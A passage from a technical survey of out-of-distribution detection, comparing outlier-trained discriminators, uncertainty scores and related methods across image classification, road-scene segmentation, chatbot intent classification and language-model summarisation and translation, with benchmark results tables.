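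The last row of the table shows a version of WOODS in which a discriminator, a small separate network, reads the classifier's final features and decides whether the input is familiar. It has the lowest error of all when the training outliers come from the same source as the unfamiliar test inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected it to do worse than the energy score when the source changes, and they report seeing this in some experiments. Their reason is that the energy score already detects some unfamiliar inputs before any outlier training, while an untrained discriminator can only guess.

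Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their settings using a validation set that included images from the outlier source. A company with only an unlabelled stream would have to pay someone to pick out a few real outliers, or choose the settings without them.

In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) later made the discriminator central to the method. Their method first uses the gradients of a trained classifier to pick likely outliers from the mixture, then trains a binary classifier to separate them from the labelled familiar data. They prove error bounds for both the filtering and the final classifier. The method still depends on where the outliers come from, because the filter can only select from inputs that have already arrived.

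### Generated outliers

Outliers for training can be generated instead of collected. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real familiar ones. The generator learns to imitate the familiar data, as usual, but its loss has an extra term that rewards images the classifier is unsure about. These two aims conflict, so the generator ends up making images at the edge of the familiar data. The classifier trains alongside the other two networks and learns to assign equal probability to every class on these images.

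On points in a plane, this worked as intended. An ordinary generator covered the middle of the familiar clusters, and the new generator covered their edges. Handwritten digits were harder, and some of the generated "outliers" still looked like digits.

The table compares generated outliers with the real ones from the earlier experiment, using FPR95 in per cent on LSUN.

| Familiar data | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
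|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.7 | 0.0 (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 89.5 (house numbers) | 60.9 |

Generated images work much better as training outliers than a badly chosen set of real images, and slightly worse than a well-chosen one. A detector trained with them on CIFAR-10 still misses three in five scene images. The comparison probably overstates how well all the trained methods perform, because the researchers used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose settings such as the weight of the outlier term, which an engineer can't do without knowing what inputs will arrive.

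Image generators have improved greatly since 2017. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to produce photorealistic outliers from unlikely regions near the familiar classes. A network can no longer reject the outliers just because they are blurry, as it could with the early method. But if every training outlier comes from a diffusion model and every familiar image from a camera, a discriminator may learn to tell them apart by incidental traces of the generator.

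### Conditions for carrying over

Some limits hold whatever the training outliers are. Any detector that accepts some inputs will miss everything from an OOD source made up only of things it accepts, such as very lifelike toy cats. Shafaei and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the error on one distribution can't be inferred from a low error on another. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* If the OOD data may follow any distribution, no algorithm can learn to detect them reliably from familiar data alone. They also found restricted settings in which learning is possible, so in practice it matters which restrictions an application satisfies.

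The experiments suggest that training outliers carry over best to other outliers when the familiar data are narrow, such as house numbers, a single ImageNet class or one machine in good order. The network then has to learn what the familiar data look like, and nearly everything else looks different. When the familiar data are broad, the outliers need to be varied, and some must be close enough to the familiar images that general appearance can't separate them. For CIFAR-10, Tiny Images met these conditions but OpenImages did not.

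One way training outliers can be close to the familiar data is by sharing its camera, file format and recording conditions. This is the easiest kind of closeness to achieve, because engineers can collect familiar and unfamiliar examples with the same equipment. For a driving system, photographs of unusual objects taken by the car's own cameras are therefore better than a larger set from the web.

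When it is unclear whether the training outliers are representative, it is worth combining the discriminator's score with the classifier's own. Adding the classifier's score to the discriminator trained on house numbers cut the FPR95 from 100% to zero on uniform noise and from 96% to 55% on classrooms. The energy score also gave WOODS a starting point that the separate network lacked. The benefit is limited by how well the classifier's score works, and it did not work very well on faces and CIFAR-100 images.

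An engineer can estimate the remaining risk with the same design as the three-dataset test. With outliers from ten sources, the engineer can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each source has been held out once. The average result predicts performance on a new source only if that source differs from the ten about as much as they differ from one another, so it is safer to plan around the worst result.

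## Road scenes, where many labels are ambiguous

A driving system must detect unfamiliar objects and locate them. It usually relies on semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel of an image a class label such as road, car or pedestrian. The most widely used training set is Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from German cities, labelled with 19 classes. An OOD detector for this task scores each pixel, so the pixels of a sofa in the road should score differently from those of the road around it.

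Even familiar street scenes contain many ambiguous labels. This data uncertainty affects a classifier's softmax score but not a discriminator's score, so segmentation is the strongest practical case for a dedicated discriminator.

### Why familiar pixels look uncertain

Bevandić and colleagues list several sources of uncertainty in road scenes. Most segmentation networks predict labels at a quarter of the image's resolution or less, so they can't place the border between a car and the road exactly. Distant and dark parts of a scene are hard to label. The annotations are also inconsistent, because some small vans are labelled "car" and others "truck", and a low pavement looks much like a road. When Bevandić and colleagues mapped the maximum softmax probability over their test images, the uncertainty was concentrated on borders, small objects and distant parts of the scene, all of which occur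 in most training images.

Unfamiliar objects cover so few pixels that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. One part of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for road scenes, tests the detection of obstacles on the road. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) reports that obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in this part, and that the familiar pixels counted in the test make up 39%. A million pixels therefore include about 1,200 obstacle pixels and 391,000 familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reports that the maximum softmax probability flags 16.6% of the familiar pixels when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. In those million pixels, that is about 65,000 false alarms and 1,140 correct ones.

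Studies of road scenes call this 16.6% the FPR95, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich do. The road-scene studies also report average precision, which for a random score is roughly the share of OOD pixels in the test.

### A separate network for road scenes

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues trained a discriminator on crops from driving images and ImageNet photographs in about equal numbers. They labelled every driving pixel as familiar and every ImageNet pixel as OOD. Many of the OOD labels are wrong, since ImageNet also contains cars, people and roads, but sampling the two sources about equally limits the harm. Bevandić and colleagues estimate that cars appear in about one ImageNet photograph in 100 and in almost every driving image. If car pixels are 100 times as common in the driving data as in the ImageNet data, the ideal discriminator gives a car pixel a 100/101 chance of being familiar,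 or about 99%.

Bevandić and colleagues tested the discriminator on WildDash, a set of deliberately difficult road images. Its test set has 141 familiar images and 15 OOD ones, which include indoor scenes, noise and five artificially altered driving images. They considered the altered images too close to ordinary ones to count as OOD, so they also reported results without them. The table gives average precision in per cent.

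| Detector | Driving images used in training | Complete test | Without altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Cityscapes | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Maximum softmax | Cityscapes and WildDash validation | 19.3 | 17.6 |
| Discriminator | Cityscapes | 24.8 | 32.1 |
| Discriminator | Vistas | 67.4 | 89.2 |
| Discriminator | Cityscapes and WildDash validation | 71.4 | 96.2 |

About 10% of the test images are out-of-distribution, so the softmax score from the Cityscapes network is hardly better than a random score. The discriminator does much better, but only with the right driving data.

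The discriminator trained on Cityscapes alone rejected every WildDash test image, familiar or not. It also flagged 93.8% of the pixels in Vistas, another driving dataset, as unfamiliar. Bevandić and colleagues attribute this to Cityscapes images all coming from the same camera. A network can separate such images from ImageNet by their general look, and will then treat any other camera's pictures as unfamiliar. Vistas has six times as many training images, from many places, cameras and kinds of weather. The discriminator trained on it flagged 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels and 99.99% of the pixels in a set of general photographs without road classes.

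The Cityscapes discriminator's flagging of WildDash images was partly justified, because the segmentation network trained on Cityscapes did badly on them. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure of segmentation quality, was 70% on Cityscapes and 24% on WildDash. For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels correctly given that label by the number that either have the label or received it, then averages over the classes. A warning about the whole dataset would have been reasonable, but a detector that flags everything can't pick out the indoor scenes.

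The best version had an advantage because it was trained on 70 WildDash validation images, which come from the same benchmark as the test. The Vistas version is a better guide to performance on new roads, although Bevandić and colleagues used accuracy on the same 70 images to decide when to stop training. Training on those images also had a drawback, since some of them show animals on the road and the discriminator trained on them classified ducks on the road as familiar.

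### Objects inside a familiar scene

WildDash labels whole images as OOD, but a car is more likely to encounter one strange object in an ordinary street, so Bevandić and colleagues pasted photographs of animals into Vistas scenes. They compared the earlier detectors with a new discriminator that was also trained on ImageNet objects pasted into driving images. The table gives average precision in per cent. "Real animals" are eight Vistas photographs that already contained animals, and the last column gives results for familiar objects copied elsewhere in the same image.

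| Detector | Large pasted animals | Small pasted animals | Real animals | Familiar objects, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, Cityscapes | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Discriminator, whole images only | 13.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Discriminator, with pasted objects | 87.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 | 19.7 |

The discriminator trained only on whole images, here the Vistas version, did worse than the softmax score. Its training images contained no borders between familiar and OOD pixels, so it could succeed in training by judging the scene as a whole. Training with pasted objects corrected this, but it also taught the network to detect pasting. The last column should be low, because a copied car is still a familiar object, and Bevandić and colleagues accept that part of the success on pasted animals came from recognising the pasting. Real animals were much harder to detect, though that figure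 is rough because it comes from only eight photographs.

The animals are also easy test outliers. ImageNet contains hundreds of kinds of animal, so the discriminator had trained on cats, dogs and birds as outliers. Shafaei and colleagues advise against this kind of overlap, saying that training and test outliers should have no labels in common.

### One network with two outputs

A car may not have enough computing power to run a separate discriminator network on every camera image. In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) put the discriminator and the segmentation classifier on one set of shared features. One output predicts the class of each pixel, and the other predicts whether the pixel is OOD. When the OOD output exceeds a threshold, it overrides the class prediction. Sharing features in this way later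 also improved detection in image classification.

They compared this network with other ways of training on the same outliers, which were ImageNet objects, some pasted into Vistas scenes. One test mixed WildDash images with an equal amount of LSUN, so random scoring would give 50%. The other used WildDash images with pasted animals. The first two columns give average precision and the third gives mIoU on WildDash, all in per cent.

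| Method | Whole OOD images | Pasted animals | Segmentation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 55.7 | 6.0 | 49.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, no outliers | 63.4 | 13.2 | 47.3 |
| Background class | 98.9 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 98.8 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.5 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Two outputs | 99.3 | 46.8 | 47.4 |

Monte Carlo dropout estimates model uncertainty by running the network 50 times with different parts switched off. It helps a little, but every method trained on outliers does far better. The yes-or-no outputs detect the most animals but give the worst segmentation. Outlier Exposure and the two-output network balance detection and segmentation better.

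The two-output network may have beaten Outlier Exposure by five points on animals because Outlier Exposure still computes its outlier score from the softmax. Bevandić and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure raised many false alarms at the borders between classes. The size of the lead is uncertain, however. When they rebuilt the two-output network on other standard architectures, its result on animals ranged from 36.9% to 56.2%, and they did not repeat the comparison with Outlier Exposure on those architectures.

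On the WildDash benchmark, overexposed images lowered mIoU by 35% for the two-output network and 24% for Outlier Exposure. Lens distortion lowered it by 22% and 7%, respectively. The two-output network tended to reject such images entirely, including the cars and roads. It also rejected people photographed indoors, whom the Outlier Exposure network could still label as people. Whether rejecting a badly overexposed image is a fault depends on whether the car should stop relying on its camera in that situation.

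Pasting mattered again. The two-output network's average precision on animals was 46.0% with it and 2.9% without it. Both versions scored above 99% on whole OOD images, so a benchmark made only of whole images would not have shown the difference.

*Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2024) allows a rough comparison between a later version of the two-output network and a Dirichlet prior network. Its results come from Fishyscapes, a benchmark with one set of real objects left on roads and another of objects pasted into street scenes. On the real objects, average precision was 30.9% for the two-output network and 34.3% for the prior network, but FPR95 was 22% for the two-output network and 47% for the prior network. The maximum softmax probability had an average precision of only 1.8%. The two detectors used different segmentation networks,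 so their training on outliers may not explain the gap in FPR95.

### Labelling regions instead of pixels

Since 2022, many detectors have used Mask2Former, a segmentation network that divides an image into regions, called masks, and then classifies each region. In *Mask2Anomaly*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024) attribute the high uncertainty around objects to judging every pixel separately. In *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation*, Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) found that region-level predictions helped even without training on outliers, and that their own region-based score reduced false alarms at borders.

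A score called RbA, short for "rejected by all", can separate ambiguous pixels from unfamiliar ones. It adds up a pixel's support for every known class, after the tanh function has limited each class to at most 1. For example, a pixel on a kerb might get support of 0.5 for "road" and 0.5 for "pavement", while a pixel on a strange object gets 0.05 for each. A softmax over these two classes could give 50–50 in both cases. RbA gives totals of 0.92 and 0.10, so only the strange object looks unfamiliar. The energy score separated ambiguous from unfamiliar logits in a similar way. Confusing doubt at borders with unfamiliarity is therefore a weakness of particular scores, and the case for a separate discriminator is weaker than it was in 2018.

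Delić and colleagues combine the two kinds of signal in a score called UNO. They add an outlier class to the segmentation network, then subtract the highest probability among the known classes from the outlier probability. For an ideal classifier with a background class, the score equals 1 − p(in|x) − p(in|x) c(x), so it ranks inputs by the sum of the scores s1 and s2 from the earlier comparison.

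The tests used RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs of unusual objects on roads. With real training outliers, average precision was 66.2% for uncertainty alone, 80.4% for the outlier class alone and 88.5% for the two combined. With generated outliers, the figures were 70.4%, 54.2% and 82.4%, in the same order. Uncertainty gave false alarms at borders and the outlier class gave them on some familiar objects, so adding the two removed many of these errors. As in image classification, the uncertainty score helped most when the training outliers were poor.

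### Results in 2025 and 2026

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* has the obstacle track described above and an anomaly track of 100 images, where any object outside the known classes counts as an anomaly. The table compares methods by the source of their score and their use of outliers. Average precision (AP) and FPR95 are percentages. Maskomaly computes its score from Mask2Former's regions without further training. PixOOD models each known class using features from the pretrained model DINOv2. UEM is an external module that compares how likely a pixel is under the outliers and under the familiar data, so it is the closest successor to the 2018 discriminator.

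| Method | Training outliers | Source of the score | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | Segmentation network | 28.0 | 72.1 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maskomaly | None | Segmentation network | 93.4 | 6.9 | – | – |
| PixOOD | None | Separate detector | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| UNO | Generated | Segmentation network with outlier class | 96.1 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 0.6 |
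| UNO | Real | Segmentation network with outlier class | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| UEM | Real | Separate module | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
| LARAD | Pasted objects | Added branch and softmax | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.1 |

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), the newest method here, freezes a segmentation network and trains an extra branch to find unfamiliar objects. A map of the network's softmax uncertainty directs the branch to suspicious areas. On RoadAnomaly, the full system had an average precision of 94.1%. Replacing the uncertainty map with a blank one lowered this to 93.3%, while using fewer kinds of training outlier lowered it to 89.4%, so the variety of outliers contributed more than the uncertainty map.

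Some of LARAD's outliers are familiar street objects, such as bins, that the researchers moved onto the road. They chose these because a detector trained on objects from other photo collections may respond only to strange textures. The 2018 control test counted flagging a copied familiar object as a mistake, but Mu and colleagues want detectors to do this because a bin in the driving lane is dangerous even though the network can recognize bins.

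Most leading methods train on outliers, but how much this helps depends on the test. In the obstacle results that Shoeb and colleagues collected, the six methods with the highest average precision all trained on outliers. On LostAndFound, whose images resemble those in Cityscapes, PixOOD came first at 85.1% without training on outliers. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a segmentation network's regions with CLIP and reaches 92.8% on the anomaly track, close to Maskomaly. *Prior2Former* (2025) applies evidential learning to regions, also without outliers.

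Shoeb and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They built a segmentation network on DINOv2 and scored pixels by softmax entropy, with and without training the network to give high entropy on pasted outliers. This training raised average precision from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. The LostAndFound result slightly exceeds PixOOD's, so a simple uncertainty score can compete with specialised detectors once the network has trained on outliers. The training also lowered mIoU by about two points. UEM avoids this drop because it leaves the segmentation network unchanged.

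These benchmarks are easier than driving. Shoeb and colleagues note that the two they studied score only the road area and, in their object-level measures, discard detections smaller than 50 pixels. The obstacle track also sets the threshold for those measures using the correct answers, which an engineer would not have.

### Unfamiliar roads

Laskar and colleagues collected a harder test set from crowded Indian roads, with unfamiliar objects such as potholes, piles of stones and roadside goods. They trained detectors either on similar Indian scenes or on Cityscapes, then tested them on the same 980 images. The table gives the results as percentages.

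| Method | Training outliers | Indian training: AP | Indian training: FPR95 | Cityscapes training: AP | Cityscapes training: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 20.3 | 39.4 | 11.4 | 73.7 |
| RbA | No | 75.7 | 73.4 | 43.3 | 97.3 |
| RbA | Yes | 79.1 | 3.9 | 56.4 | 80.7 |
| UNO | Yes | 71.4 | 3.0 | 55.5 | 92.9 |

When the training roads matched the test roads, adding outliers to the training data improved RbA's average precision only slightly but cut its FPR95 from 73% to 4%. EAM, another region-based method, had an FPR95 of 5.9% without outliers, so they are not always necessary.

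After training on Cityscapes, every method in the table flagged more than 70% of familiar pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. For UNO, this false-positive rate (FPR95) rose from 3% to 93%. The 2018 discriminator failed in much the same way when moved from Cityscapes to Vistas, so neither region-based scores nor outliers have solved the problem. LARAD also shows signs of this problem. Mu and colleagues report false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, which were absent from its training scenes.

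More varied familiar data can help. In the 2019 study, replacing Cityscapes with Vistas raised the two-output network's average precision from 67% to 99% on whole OOD images and from 14% to 47% on pasted animals. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead generate training images that contain both new objects and changed conditions, so that the network learns to flag the objects but not the conditions. Their method's average precision on the obstacle track, 95.3%, is the highest that Mu and colleagues list, but Laskar and colleagues do not include the method in their main comparison on Indian roads.

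## Text classifiers and language models

A bank's chatbot can handle certain requests, such as checking a balance or moving money between accounts, but customers also ask about other things. The chatbot usually relies on an intent classifier, which assigns each request to one action from a fixed list. Like the cat-and-dog classifier, it may have no output for "none of these", so it may treat a question about football results as a balance enquiry. Researchers call requests that fall outside the list out-of-scope. Most of them are near-OOD data, because people phrase them much like any other request.

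### Three detectors for out-of-scope requests

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of catching these requests on a dataset built for the purpose, now usually called CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests that cover 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the style is similar, and the differences in meaning can be small too. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not. The crowd workers often missed the boundary themselves, and only about 69% of the requests they wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out-of-scope.

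Each intent has 100 training requests. The standard version has 100 out-of-scope requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Larson and colleagues never put out-of-scope requests written for the same prompt in both training and testing, and they used at most four requests per prompt. The out-of-scope test requests therefore cover different topics from the training ones, but both sets come from the same collection process.

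The first detector applies a threshold to the classifier's top probability. The second adds a 151st class for out-of-scope requests. The third is a separate binary classifier that decides whether a request is in scope before it reaches the intent classifier. The table gives results for BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the requests, and for a smaller convolutional network (CNN). Accuracy is the share of in-scope requests that receive the right intent, and recall is the share of out-of-scope requests detected, both in per cent.

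| Detector | Out-of-scope training data | BERT accuracy | BERT recall | CNN accuracy | CNN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | 96.2 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 30.9 |
| Extra class | 100 requests | 96.9 | 40.3 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| Extra class | 250 requests | 96.7 | 59.2 | 91.0 | 34.2 |
| Separate classifier | 250 requests | 94.4 | 46.5 | 89.8 | 25.6 |
| Separate classifier | 250 requests and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 | 90.1 | 39.7 |

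With BERT, the separate classifier catches fewer out-of-scope requests than the threshold, even though it was trained on 250 of them. The extra class beats the threshold only when it is trained on 250 examples. The highest recall in the study was 66%, from an extra class in Rasa, a chatbot toolkit.

This was a hard test for the separate classifier. To keep the two classes closer in size, Larson and colleagues trained the first version on only 1,000 in-scope requests, fewer than seven per intent. The second version used all 15,000, but 98% of its outliers were Wikipedia sentences, which don't read like requests to a chatbot. BERT could separate most of them from the in-scope requests by style alone, which may be why its recall fell. A discriminator trained on OpenImages had the same weakness on CIFAR-100 images. But the CNN's recall rose, so style can't be the whole explanation.

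The recall figures also depend on each detector's threshold. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, counting "out-of-scope" as one more intent, which favours in-scope accuracy over recall. The threshold could also be unstable. Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31% to 1% when each intent had 50 training requests instead of 100.

### Later intent detectors

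*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses CLINC150's out-of-scope requests only for evaluation, on the grounds that an OOD detector should not see them during training. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of an extra class or a separate classifier trained on them.

Better text features have helped detectors that rely on a threshold. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines a general sentence encoder with one adapted to the chatbot's subject, and calibrates a threshold on the result. On several intent benchmarks, it reports gains of 8–20% over recent methods in F1 for out-of-scope requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged requests that are out-of-scope).

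A deployed system can use a classifier's uncertainty to decide which requests to send to a larger model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Its intent classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The uncertainty score measures how poorly patterns learned from the training requests reconstruct a new request's features. If the score is low, the system accepts the classifier's label. If it is high, Llama 3.1-8B, a much larger language model, receives descriptions of the classifier's top three intents and either picks one or outputs "out-of-scope".

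Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned the language model without any real out-of-scope requests. They paired ordinary requests with three wrong intents each, so that the correct answer was "out-of-scope". This provides training outliers with almost no effort, and they have exactly the same style as the familiar data.

On real requests from their own system, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% when the language model processed every request. Precision stayed at about 51%, so almost half the requests it flagged were in scope. Using the uncertainty score to select requests for the language model did not lower the overall F1, which was 0.857 with moderate selection and 0.850 when every request went to the language model. On live chatbot data from three other businesses, out-of-scope recall was between 74% and 84%.

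### Why perplexity is a weak signal

A model that summarises or translates has no short list of classes. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it chooses from a vocabulary of thousands. The natural counterpart of the maximum softmax probability is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds the text on average. For an input x and an output of T tokens, it is

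perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)).

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 0.9. A detector based on perplexity treats high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar input.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity often fails to detect unfamiliar inputs. When they gave CNN and Daily Mail articles to a summariser trained on BBC articles, its perplexity was usually lower than on new BBC articles, and the AUROC was 42%. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence can have low perplexity because each word makes the next easy to predict, even when the sentence has nothing to do with the article.

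Perplexity can also be high on familiar input. A news article has many good summaries, so the model spreads its probability over many possible words. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, point out that this is data uncertainty, the same problem a softmax score has with the curled-up cat. They expect perplexity to work better in translation, where the source sentence leaves fewer acceptable choices.

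### A discriminator on the model's features

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with scores computed from the model's internal features. They averaged the final-layer features over the input's tokens to get one list of numbers per document, and did the same for the output. Their discriminator is a logistic regression, a simple binary classifier, trained on these averages. Training it does not change the language model.

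For the summariser, the familiar class was 10,000 BBC articles and the outliers were 10,000 documents from C4, a collection of English web pages. For English-to-French translation, the familiar class was 100,000 sentence pairs from WMT15, the translator's training data, and the outliers were 100,000 pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text.

They also tested Mahalanobis distance, both in its ordinary form and in a relative form that uses the same outliers. If MD(z) is the squared distance from the features z to the familiar data, and MD₀(z) is the squared distance to the background text, the relative score is

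RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

Each distance comes from fitting a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, so the relative score is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of a density ratio. It estimates the same quantity as a discriminator, but models each source separately instead of learning the boundary between them. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, the squared terms would cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression.

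In the summarisation test, near-OOD documents were news articles from other publishers, and far-OOD documents were personal stories from Reddit and casual conversations. The translation test sets included news, online discussions, legal and medical texts, software manuals, film subtitles and the Koran, with no clear division into near and far. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the last column is the mean over nine test sets. Perplexity comes from the output, and the other scores from the input features.

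| Score | Uses background text | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | 38 publishers (near) | Reddit (far) | Conversations (far) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 | 47.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 69.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 84.3 |
| Binary classifier | Yes | 99.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 86.4 |

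The binary classifier does best on near-OOD news, whereas discriminators trained on OpenImages failed on near-OOD images. A likely reason is that its background text, C4, comes from the open web and so probably includes many news articles, perhaps from the same publishers as the test sets. The discriminator therefore had to learn what distinguishes BBC articles from other news as well as from recipes and shopping pages. The exact choice of background text made little difference, at least in translation, where sentences from C4 worked about as well as ParaCrawl.

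Both methods that use background text failed on the legal texts, with an AUROC of 48.5% for the binary classifier and 38.9% for the relative distance. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the translator's training data than any other test set. The translator also produced its best translations on them, so accepting them did little harm.

### Deciding when to show the output

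Engineers may want to keep a good summary of a CNN article even though the article is OOD. Ren and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 400 summaries from one to five. They then used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each score predicted the ratings.

On BBC articles, the correlation with the ratings was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the relative distance from the output features. On conversations, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.07. Over all four kinds of document, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for the relative distance and 0.42 for a simple combination of the two. These correlations are modest, but combining the two kinds of score helped, as it did with images.

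Ren and colleagues preferred the relative distance for this purpose, although the binary classifier detected more OOD documents. The relative distance placed articles from other publishers between BBC articles and conversations. The binary classifier gave similar scores to conversations and to other publishers' articles, so it couldn't show how far a document was from the familiar data.

### The same detector with and without outliers

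Averaging the features of all the tokens can hide what makes a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens, each with two features. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar sequences, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average of token features with a learned weighted one. For each of several learned directions, it gives more weight to tokens whose features point that way, then compares the weighted average with the one for the whole training set. It sums the squared differences to get a distance d². If every token gets equal weight, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

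AP-OOD can learn from familiar text alone by making d² small on it, with an extra term that stops all the directions from shrinking to zero. When outliers are available, it treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is familiar and trains with the same binary loss as a discriminator. The detector has the same form in both cases, so comparing them can show what the outliers add.

Hofmann and colleagues used the same summarisation and translation tasks as Ren and colleagues, but trained their own translator. Their training outliers were 10,000 documents from C4 for summarisation and 100,000 sentence pairs from ParaCrawl for translation. The table gives averages, in per cent, over four summarisation test sets and eight translation test sets. Perplexity and entropy come from the output, and the other scores from the input features.

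| Method | Training outliers | Summarisation AUROC | Summarisation FPR95 | Translation AUROC | Translation FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 63.8 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Entropy | No | 79.3 | 56.3 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 88.4 | 39.7 | 71.0 | 80.5 |
| AP-OOD | No | 98.9 | 4.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 93.3 | 22.8 | 79.2 | 59.1 |
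| Binary classifier | Yes | 99.7 | 1.0 | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| AP-OOD | Yes | 99.9 | 0.1 | 88.3 | 49.4 |

In summarisation, AP-OOD without training outliers came close to the binary classifier, so much of the discriminator's lead over Mahalanobis distance was not due to outliers alone. However, Hofmann and colleagues did use some outlier text to choose AP-OOD's settings. On the far-OOD sets of Reddit stories and conversations, every method was nearly perfect with eight or more outliers, except the relative distance, which needed many more. The familiar data here, BBC articles, are narrow, so this matches the results with small outlier sets for images.

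Detecting unfamiliar inputs is much harder in translation. Training on outliers helps on average, but using ParaCrawl as the outliers raised AP-OOD's FPR95 from 62% to 80% on medical texts and from 89% to 96% on legal texts. This training apparently made the detector less sensitive to some of the differences that had marked these texts as unfamiliar.

The two studies' results for perplexity in translation conflict. On texts about information technology, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 34%, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 91%. The lower data uncertainty of translation can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same task. But the earlier study trained its translator for two million steps and the later one for 100,000, so perplexity may depend heavily on the particular model. If so, it would be risky to adopt perplexity without testing it on the model in use.

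### Outliers written by language models

Developers of a new chatbot rarely have a collection of out-of-scope requests, but a language model can write thousands of them. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* with two classifiers, one for toxic comments and one for harmful chatbot responses. Llama 3 70B wrote the outliers. For near OOD, its instructions included real in-distribution examples. For far OOD, it first wrote a few examples and then used them as a guide for the rest. Abbas and colleagues then trained Llama-2 13B with an extra class for the outliers. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

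| Familiar data | Test outliers | Maximum softmax | Energy | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic and non-toxic comments | Maths problems (far) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments | Film reviews (near) | 92.3 | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful and safe responses | Maths problems (far) | 91.4 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful and safe responses | Sexual content, drugs and weapons (near) | 89.7 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |

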